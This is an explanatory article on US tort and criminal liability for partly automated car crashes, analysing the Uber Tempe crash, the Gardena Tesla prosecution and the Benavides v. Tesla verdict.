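# Fault in the Uber and Tesla automated-driving crashes, and what it means for AI liability

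## How do negligence and product liability differ when an automated car crashes?

When a partly automated car injures or kills someone in the United States, the victim or the family can sue on two main grounds. Negligence is liability for failing to take the care a reasonable person or company would have taken. Strict product liability is a seller's liability for harm caused by a defective product, even if the seller took care. Both belong to tort law, which lets people recover money for wrongful injuries. State judges made most of those rules case by case, so the details vary by state. A prosecutor may also bring criminal charges in a separate proceeding with a stricter standard of proof.

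Two sets of cases have applied these rules to cars that do part of the driving. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and prosecutors charged only the person behind the wheel. In 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault for a fatal crash on the driver and 33% on Tesla (*Benavides v. Tesla*).

### Who has to watch the road

Engineers usually grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, by how much of the driving it takes over. The scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. SAE classes Levels 0 to 2 as driver support and only Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving, as the trade publication The Robot Report explains. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system. It steers and controls speed while a human must watch the road throughout.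 Collision warnings fall outside the scale, and crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking can accompany automation at any level. A plaintiff can therefore challenge a car's emergency braking and its driver assistance separately.

The developer of a prototype robotaxi wants the system to do all the driving eventually. While the system is unfinished, the company employs a safety operator to sit in the test vehicle, watch the automated system and take over when it fails. The operator and a Tesla Autopilot user look much alike to a bystander, but their legal positions are very different because the Autopilot user is a customer supervising a product, while the operator is an employee working in a car that the developer has not put on the market.

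Each system also has an operational design domain, the roads and conditions for which its makers designed it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling in *Benavides*, records that Tesla called the plaintiffs' definition of the term accurate but incomplete, because at Level 2 the driver decides when it is appropriate to engage the system. If that is right, a car that lets its owner switch on driver assistance outside that domain is working as intended. The alternative view is that the software should refuse to engage there.

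Automation complacency is the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. According to the same order, Robert Sumwalt, as chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, acknowledged that highly automated systems can have this effect because people perceive them as reliable. That perception can be reasonable. A driver whose car has held its lane on hundreds of trips has decent evidence that a glance away is safe, and a better system gives the driver fewer failures to learn from. Carmakers respond by monitoring the driver. Some systems measure torque on the steering wheel, which the NTSB considered a poor measure of attention, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. Others point a camera at the driver's face.

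### Negligence

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer by the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, sets out four elements that a plaintiff must ordinarily prove:

- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff some level of care. Motorists owe reasonable care to pedestrians and other drivers.
- Breach: the defendant fell short of it.
- Harm: the plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognizes.
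- Causation: the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them was direct enough. Defendants typically answer only for injuries that they could reasonably have anticipated.

A motorist who kills someone while looking at a phone will usually satisfy all four elements of negligence. Switching on driver assistance does not change that, because a driver using a Level 2 system is still responsible for watching the road.

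Companies can also be negligent. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers, explains that they must take reasonable care in designing, manufacturing and warning about a product. A company breaches this duty if it omits precautions that a prudent company would have taken, given how foreseeable the risk was, how serious the harm was and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Omitting a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident without it and *L* the size of the loss.

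Negligence concerns conduct. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts in ordinary negligence suits over car design look at the manufacturer's policies, its deliberate decisions about what to release and the fatality rates of the product line. He sees no reason why self-driving software should be harder to judge this way. Courts can find a company careless without decoding its neural network, just as they can find a driver careless without neuroscience.

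### Strict product liability

A plaintiff who sues over a defective product does not have to prove carelessness. It is generally enough to prove that a commercial seller of such products sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury, according to the Congressional Research Service. One rationale is that a business can bear or insure against the loss better than an injured individual can. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) reports that courts adopted the doctrine widely from the 1960s and that many state legislatures cut back what plaintiffs could recover from the 1980s. The plaintiff need not be the buyer, so a pedestrian can sue the maker of the car that hit her. The National Academies note that after a crash, plaintiffs typically sue drivers for negligence, while claims against manufacturers more often allege a defect.

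Product liability requires a sale, or at least a commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan stresses this limit for AI models that a developer only uses internally, and the same reasoning seems to cover a prototype car that its developer owns and operates. A victim would have to sue that developer for negligence, but could still bring product claims against whoever sold the developer the base vehicle or the sensors.

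A product can have a defect in its design, in its warnings or in the manufacture of a single unit. Automated-driving cases are mostly about design and warnings. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, shared by every unit, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. American courts have two tests for design defects, both from the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Courts do not have to follow the Restatements, but they often do.

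Under the consumer-expectations test, from the Second Restatement (1965), a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary buyers would expect when used as intended or in a way the seller could reasonably foresee. This includes foreseeable misuse, which is wrong or careless use that a manufacturer should expect and may have to design against. Under the risk-utility test of the Third Restatement (1998), the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

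Courts have split over the choice between them. Justice Pariente (2015), writing for the Florida Supreme Court in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation*, an asbestos case, said that the Third Restatement brings negligence back into strict liability because foreseeable risk and alternative designs focus attention on the manufacturer's conduct. Her opinion quotes Wisconsin's high court, which went further and said that plaintiffs who must prove everything negligence requires and also produce a safer design face a higher bar than in a negligence suit. Pennsylvania's high court worried that a novel product, with no alternative to compare it to, might escape liability. The Third Restatement does have an exception for designs so dangerous and so useless that no informed person would choose them, but the plaintiff has to prove that too. Defenders of risk-utility reply that ordinary people have no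 settled expectations about complicated machinery, which leaves jurors guessing. That reply has some force for driver assistance, since few buyers could say what their car should do about a parked truck at a junction.

Strict product liability is therefore closer to negligence than its name suggests. Ramakrishnan regards the risk-utility test and the law on warnings as close to negligence in content. He thinks even the consumer-expectations test tends in practice to let jurors infer carelessness from how a product behaved. The remaining differences are partly procedural. In California, once the plaintiff has shown that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The state's jury instructions also differ: under the negligence instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, while the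 design instruction lists the gravity and likelihood of harm and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. Ramakrishnan thinks the design instruction leads jurors to focus more on the finished product and less on how the company tested it.

### Failure to warn

A well-designed product can still be defective if it comes with inadequate instructions or warnings about a risk that is not obvious. This defect is called failure to warn. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal in *Benavides*, argues that no manufacturer should have to tell drivers that distraction can kill. That is hard to dispute, but drivers who know that phones are dangerous may still not know which obstacles the car's software ignores. Failure to warn about those obstacles is a more promising claim for a plaintiff.

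Causation is hard to prove in a failure-to-warn claim, because the plaintiff has to show that the driver would have read the warning and acted on it. Ramakrishnan describes how courts ease this problem with a "heeding presumption," which lets the plaintiff reach the jury on fairly weak evidence. Warnings also affect the consumer-expectations test. Geistfeld's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that consumers who have been adequately warned of a product's inherent dangers do not expect it to eliminate all risk. Automation complacency complicates this for cars, because months of uneventful driving teach drivers that they don't need to stay alert, even though the manual tells them to.

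### The attention camera: a worked example

As an invented example, suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars with driver assistance but no camera to check whether the driver is paying attention. Cameras would have cost $50 a car, or $5 million in all, and would have prevented two deaths over the life of the cars. The parties value each death at $10 million.

In a negligence suit, Hand's formula compares the burden of fitting the camera, $5 million ($50 per car), with the expected loss without it, $20 million ($200 per car). A reasonable company would have fitted the camera if it knew or should have known about the risk. The plaintiff needs evidence of that knowledge, such as earlier crash reports, data on how often drivers looked away, a supplier's quotation, or minutes of the meeting where managers rejected the camera. If nobody could have foreseen the problem when the cars went on sale, the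 claim fails even though the camera would have cost less than the expected loss.

The risk-utility test uses the same calculation, but the most important witness is now an engineer. The plaintiff has to show that a working camera was feasible at the time, what it would have cost and how many crashes it would have prevented. The manufacturer will argue that the benefits are smaller and the costs higher. It might argue that the camera fails in the dark, or that its false alarms lead people to switch off a useful system. Such side effects are a real concern, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car brake for phantom threats and cause a rear-end collision. The margin is large in the invented case, where the drawbacks would have to exceed $15 million before the camera stopped being worthwhile.

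Under the consumer-expectations test, jurors decide whether an ordinary buyer would have expected the car to notice a driver staring at a phone, so they do not need the $5 million or the $20 million figure. The evidence is advertising, the feature's name, the manual, owner surveys and what rival cars did. The result can differ from that of a cost-benefit analysis in either direction. A manufacturer that advertised a car able to look after its driver might lose even if the camera cost $500. One that said plainly and often that nothing was monitoring the driver's eyes might win even though a $50 camera would have saved two lives. Following industry practice helps the manufacturer but does not settle the matter. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida treated compliance with industry standards as only some evidence that a product was not defective.

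Whichever test applies, the plaintiff must show that a camera would have prevented the particular crash. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people die in these cars because of inattentive drivers, and the camera would have saved two. On those statistics alone, the chance that the camera would have saved any one of them is 20%, well short of "more likely than not." A victim's family needs evidence from the car's log, for instance that the driver looked away long enough that a camera would have triggered an alert in time for the driver to react.

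### Dividing the fault

When several parties are responsible for a death or other injury, comparative fault divides responsibility among them by percentage. In *Aubin*, the jury assigned 46.25% to Union Carbide, which had supplied the asbestos, and divided the remaining 53.75% among four companies that made building products. The question about those companies concerned their "negligence or defect," so careless conduct and defective products were measured on the same scale. Jurors have no formula for setting the percentages and instead compare the parties and settle on numbers.

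States differ on how much each defendant must pay when a jury divides fault. If a jury awards $10 million and assigns 70% of the fault to a driver and 30% to a carmaker, some states make the carmaker pay at most $3 million. Others let the victim collect the full $10 million from either defendant, a rule called joint and several liability. Few drivers have $7 million, which is one reason plaintiffs pursue the manufacturer even when the driver was plainly at fault.

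Under *respondeat superior*, an employer may be liable for torts that its employees commit within the scope of their work, and the victim does not have to show that the employer itself did anything wrong. If a developer's safety operator negligently lets a test car hit someone during a shift, the developer may be liable for that negligence and also for its own, for example in how it trained or supervised the operator. Tesla does not employ its customers, so to hold Tesla liable, a person injured by an Autopilot user must prove a defect or carelessness on Tesla's part.

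### Punishment

Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter, but neither simple negligence nor a defect is enough to justify them. The Second Restatement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, reserves them for outrageous conduct arising from an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others." Constitutional and statutory rules may also limit the amount. In the camera example, a plaintiff would look for a memo showing that managers knew about the expected deaths and chose to save the $5 million. Ramakrishnan sees a perverse incentive here, because a company that carefully studies its product's dangers creates the record that a plaintiff's lawyer will later use to prove that it knew about them.

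Criminal negligence also requires more than an ordinary lapse. The Model Penal Code, an American Law Institute template that many states have borrowed from, defines it as failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where the failure is a *gross* deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. A moment's inattention that would make someone liable in a civil suit may not meet that standard. The prosecutor must also prove the charge beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas a civil plaintiff usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely than not to be true. A criminal jury does not apportion guilt, so it can decide whether a safety operator's inattention was a crime, but it cannot assign a third of the guilt to an employer who has not been charged.

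## Who was held responsible for the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe?

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own experimental driving system on the car, a Volvo XC90. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone in the car and is the only person prosecutors charged. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no court ruled on whether the company had been careless.

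### The last six seconds

Investigators had unusually good evidence because the car recorded what its sensors detected and an interior camera filmed Vasquez. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 mph | Vasquez looks down toward the bottom of the center console. |
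| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg. The software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her. The label changes to "other," an unknown object that the software treats as stationary. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times. The software predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane. |
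| 2.6 | 45 mph | The label changes to "bicycle," with the same two predictions in turn. |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The label is "other" again. She is now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The label is "bicycle" again. She is fully in the car's path, and it is too late to steer around her. A one-second braking delay begins. |
| 1 | 43 mph | Vasquez looks up. |
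| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ends. An alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the system. She brakes 0.7 seconds after the impact. |

The software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its label and past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training covered jaywalking.

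Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression," because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no need. During that second the software rechecked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Afterwards the system would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the impact less severe. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the delay began and needed about 68 feet to stop under full braking. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so immediate full braking would probably have made the impact much slower rather than prevented it.

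The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results deserve some caution because Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, got similar results on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

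Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Records from the streaming provider show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators record unusual events, but the tablet's log shows no such activity. Her lawyers later said she had instead been reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If that is true, she was distracted by work rather than by the show, but she still wasn't watching the road.

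The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

### Causes, according to the NTSB

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the driving system. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency. It traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. "Probable cause" is a term from accident prevention, and under the NTSB's rules, its investigations do not determine liability.

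Uber used to put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017 it gave both jobs to a single operator. The company said that a new tablet had made the recording simpler and that the change let it run more cars. GM's Cruise, by contrast, used two people, Fortune (2019) reported. Uber's change removed a second person who could have noticed hazards and whose presence would have discouraged most operators from streaming a television show. The remaining operator also had to glance away from the road to use the tablet.

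Uber could have caught the phone use. It had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, they found 18 operators who had broken the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's video before the crash, although she had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. This seems to me the most damaging evidence against the company, because it knew that operators used their phones and had a camera in every car to check.

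The case against Herzberg is weaker than the list of factors suggests. Signs directed pedestrians to a crosswalk 380 feet away, and Arizona law required her to yield. But the median she crossed from had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and the city replaced the bricks with rocks after her death. The NTSB found that the methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated impairment, but called drug use only a possible reason for her unsafe crossing.

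Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission to test with an operator on board, or to show how they would keep that operator attentive.

### The settlement

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019), so no court decided the civil questions of whether Uber was negligent, whether any part of the car was defective, or how far Herzberg was responsible for her own death.

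A negligence claim would have been strong because the precautions Uber omitted, paying a second operator and having a supervisor spend an hour reviewing video, were cheap relative to a death. A defect claim against Uber would have been harder, since it had not sold the car to anyone. The family would also have needed its own witnesses, because federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages. The family could have pointed out that after the crash Uber changed its radar frequency and got Volvo's emergency braking to work alongside its own system. Courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of negligence, but may admit them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

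How a jury divided the fault between Uber and Vasquez would have made little difference to Herzberg's family. If a jury had awarded $10 million and assigned 60% of the fault to Vasquez, 25% to Uber and 15% to Herzberg, Uber would have owed $2.5 million for its own negligence and, as Vasquez's employer, another $6 million for hers. If Uber's and Vasquez's shares had been swapped, Uber would still have owed $8.5 million. Uber might have argued that watching television fell outside the scope of Vasquez's employment, but she was doing her job, though badly, while on shift in Uber's car and on a route Uber had assigned.

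Herzberg's own share would have mattered more, because it would have reduced the total. The split could also have affected punitive damages, because a jury that blamed Uber's managers would have had more reason to punish the company than a jury that blamed a single employee.

### The charging decisions

The Maricopa County Attorney would normally have handled the case but had previously worked with Uber, and passed it to neighboring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. The Yavapai County Attorney wrote in a one-page letter dated March 4, 2019, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Clearing Uber removed the conflict, so she returned the case to Maricopa County to consider other charges, and that office decided whether to charge Uber's employee.

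To convict Vasquez of negligent homicide, prosecutors would have had to prove that she caused Herzberg's death through criminal negligence, which requires a gross departure from reasonable care. Streaming a show while supervising an experimental car is good evidence of such a departure. Causation was less certain at first. In the dashcam video, Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that even a careful operator might have hit her. Polk thought the video was probably misleading and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver "would or should have seen." The NTSB's evidence supports her suspicion. Investigators found the street much brighter than it looks in the video, and in a police test, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

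Arizona law allows criminal charges against companies, but to convict Uber of a serious felony, prosecutors would generally have had to show that directors or senior managers authorized the criminal conduct or recklessly tolerated it. They could have pointed to the decision to remove the second operator and to the unwatched video. Uber would have answered that it trained operators for three weeks, banned phones, fired people for using them and broke no Arizona rule on testing. Its engineers also had a technical reason for each braking decision. A jury could easily have found reasonable doubt in that. But Polk's conclusion of "no basis" is stronger than "not enough to convict," and she reached it eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture. Without her reasons, nobody outside her office can tell whether she considered the company's supervision of its operators.

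Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offense was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if she completed her probation. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant caused a death, so the plea avoided a trial over whether Uber's software, its braking delay or its staffing had also caused Herzberg's death.

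Those arguments came up only at sentencing. Vasquez's lawyer said that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out alone, and asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only," which was to watch the road.

### Blaming the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the human closest to the failure, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's main examples are the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. She also applies the idea to the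 Tempe crash, noting that the city's police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator could be charged.

Brady's reply is good, and comparing Vasquez with the operators in Elish's other cases strengthens it. The control room at Three Mile Island gave its operators misleading information about the cooling water. The Air France pilots heard a stall warning whenever they began to do the right thing. Vasquez, by contrast, had a clear view, a working brake pedal and a simple instruction. Her phone use was also more deliberate than the drifting attention that affects anyone who monitors a reliable machine for hours. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an *Arizona State Law Journal* article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded to an alarm that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact,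 but Uber had hired her to spot hazards before any alarm sounded.

Elish's argument is more convincing as a criticism of holding only Vasquez responsible. Vasquez's attention mattered so much because Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking, limited its own system's braking and removed her colleague from the car. Uber then did little to check that she was paying attention, although the NTSB calls humans "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Streaming a show was still unacceptable, but a competent safety manager should have expected that some operator would eventually do it. Prosecutors also didn't have to choose between Vasquez and Uber, because they can charge an employee and an employer over the same death.

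The moral crumple zone only partly protected Uber, which settled with the victim's family, lost its permission to test in Arizona and received much of the NTSB's criticism. Elish says her article is about cultural perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and in Tempe her idea fits the criminal case much better than the civil one.

### The Gardena prosecution

On December 29, 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, a Los Angeles suburb, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez died at the scene. Autopilot was on. A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had braked, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

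Los Angeles prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022), in *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash involving Autopilot*, reported that this was apparently the first American felony case against a driver using a partly automated system in a fatal crash, but that the charging documents did not mention Autopilot. The charges resembled those in an ordinary case against a speeding driver who ran a red light. Riad pleaded no contest, which let him accept conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison but received two years of probation, with 90 days of house arrest and community service, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla 'Autopilot' crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. A judge later ordered him to pay just over $23,000 in restitution.

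In both prosecutions, the defendant made a deal and got probation, the company that designed the system faced no charges, and no jury considered how much automation should excuse. If anything, Riad had the weaker excuse, since a red light is easier to anticipate than a pedestrian in the dark. He had less training than Vasquez, and no employer monitored him by camera. The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who thinks it is possible to argue that Tesla's engineers should know drivers will trust such systems too much. He and others had urged Tesla to restrict Autopilot to freeways and monitor drivers better. Ford and General Motors already did both to a large extent, with infrared cameras and systems that switched off on city streets.

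The civil cases differ far more. The victims' families sued both Riad and Tesla, alleging that he was negligent and that the car was defective, partly because it lacked effective automatic emergency braking. Both suits were still pending in December 2023, when Fortune published *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000*. A lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family told the magazine that confining Autopilot to controlled-access highways would probably have prevented the crash. Because Tesla did not employ Riad, the percentage of fault a jury assigned to the company could determine how much of their loss the families recovered.

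## Why did a Miami jury put a third of the fault on Tesla, and will the verdict stand?

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages on top of its share of the compensation.

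McGee admitted fault, but Tesla could still be liable because Florida law allows an injury to have more than one legal cause. The legal basis for the punitive damages is weaker, since a Florida appeals court had refused to allow them in a similar Autopilot case five months before the verdict.

### The crash

The pretrial order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida sets out the facts. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on roads like this one, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. About 66 seconds before the impact, the screen displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. The car later detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not sound a collision alarm or brake. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had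 disabled its emergency braking.

McGee told the 911 operator that he had been looking down. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at 62 mph, and that stopping at the sign was his job. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

Tesla's software locked drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a drive after repeated warnings about inattention. It had locked McGee out 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and switch Autopilot on again, on average within two and a half minutes. On the night of the crash, it had locked him out once, and he was one warning away from a second lockout.

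### Was the design defective?

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to dismiss the case before trial. She had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could side with the plaintiffs, not whether they were right. Four weeks after the verdict, Tesla filed a motion that repeated most of its arguments and added evidence from the trial (Tesla, 2025).

The plaintiffs' simplest complaint was that Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road at all. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road has cross traffic, sharp curves and cyclists. Tesla could have blocked Autosteer there, a restriction engineers call geofencing, because the car's GPS could identify the type of road and its software already restricted speed based on it. Cadillac's Super Cruise had geofencing, and in 2017 the NTSB recommended such limits to Tesla and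 five other carmakers.

Tesla replied that of the more than 70 models offering driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 had geofencing, and that the CT6 needed it because drivers could take their hands off the wheel. SAE's guidance also left drivers to decide where to use a Level 2 system. Bloom thought the jury should weigh the Cadillac comparison. She noted that Tesla did not leave everything to drivers, since Autosteer would not engage if a door was open or a seatbelt was unfastened.

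Florida also has a state-of-the-art rule, which requires jurors in design cases to consider the technical knowledge that existed when the manufacturer made the product. The rule does little to help Tesla on geofencing, because the technology existed and the car had the necessary map data. Jurors are also required only to consider the state of the art, not to treat it as decisive.

The second complaint concerned driver monitoring. Autopilot used torque on the steering wheel to measure attention, and Tesla says McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. That suggests the sensor worked as designed, but it also illustrates the plaintiffs' point, because the system registered McGee as attentive while he was feeling around for a phone. Tesla's stronger argument is that only four cars used cameras to monitor drivers at the time.

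Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, proposed suspending Autopilot for a week after each lockout, a policy Tesla later adopted. Tesla objected that suspensions would have changed the timing of every later lockout, so nobody can know whether McGee would have had Autopilot that night. Bloom called the objection persuasive but left it to the jury. She thought that either the threat of suspension would have made McGee more careful, or his continued misuse would have made Autopilot much more likely to be unavailable. Moore's evidence that suspensions change behavior was thin. What he called an empirical study consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners.

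The claim that the car should have braked is probably the weakest of the three. According to Tesla, the car detected the Tahoe only through "shadow mode," software that gathered data for future features and could not operate the brakes. The car's emergency braking was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Tesla also says it tested top-rated 2019 cars and found that none could have avoided the crash. Moore himself thought the Tahoe's angle, the lighting and the car's speed were among the likely reasons the car did not brake.

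Bloom let this theory go to the jury because of the consumer-expectations test. The plaintiffs had to show that an ordinary buyer would have expected the car to brake or sound an alarm in time, but they did not have to find another car that would have stopped. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had given buyers some reason to expect this. In 2016 he said that Tesla's radar would trigger braking for anything large, metallic or dense, even an alien spaceship. There is no evidence that McGee heard this, but the test is about what ordinary consumers expect. Tesla's strong reply is that nobody expects a car to stop while the driver is pressing the accelerator.

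### More than one cause

Tesla's broadest defense was that McGee alone caused the crash. Bloom rejected it because Florida law treats a defect as a cause if it was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury, even if it was not the only or main cause. She found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent and that he would probably have been paying more attention without it.

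That link is open to dispute. Moore conceded that McGee might have crashed even without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other expert, admitted that it would be speculative to say he would not have been using his phone. The logs show a warning about every ten miles with Autopilot on, but there was no similar record of his attention when he drove without it. Still, someone steering by hand on a curving road has to look up often or drift out of the lane. It is reasonable to infer, though nobody measured it, that McGee would have looked up sooner without Autopilot.

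The jurors did not have to explain why they assigned Tesla 33% of the fault. The figure is consistent with the evidence that McGee, the driver, admitted almost everything, and that Tesla had logged his misuse 23 times and let him continue. Tesla argues that McGee's share should be much closer to 100%.

### The warnings

Tesla argued that every driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Bloom thought the plaintiffs' claim concerned a different danger, that of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She did not think that danger was obvious to everyone, given the product's name and Musk's statements about its safety.

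Bloom then looked at the warnings. The messages on the car's screen told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but did not mention injury or death. Florida courts treat such messages as instructions rather than warnings. The owner's manual did mention death, and Bloom said its warnings appeared clear and accurate, but McGee had never read it. In Florida that normally defeats a failure-to-warn claim for lack of causation, unless the way the manufacturer delivered the warning is the reason it wasn't read. Cummings testified that the manual, which drivers had to open on the touchscreen, was hard to use, so Bloom left the question to the jury.

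Tesla answers that McGee had not read the paper manuals for his other cars either. If so, the manual's format probably made no difference, and the claim has to depend on the messages on the screen.

### Which claims reached the jury

Bloom dismissed two of the four claims. The manufacturing-defect claim failed because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. The plaintiffs argued that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects and asked her to delay her decision because the technology was new. She called that argument "specious." The negligent-misrepresentation claim failed because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and neither Benavides Leon nor Angulo had relied on anything Tesla said.

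The remaining claims were design defect and failure to warn, both under strict liability, so the jury could award compensation without finding that Tesla had been careless.

### The award

The jury valued the losses at $129 million: $35 million for Benavides Leon's mother, $24 million for her father and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owes 33% of that, or $42.57 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $242.57 million. Some early reports gave a higher figure. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2021), a case page with later updates, includes an August 2025 report of a $329 million verdict, which counts the full $129 million instead of Tesla's share. According to the same page, the verdict was the first to find Autopilot defective.

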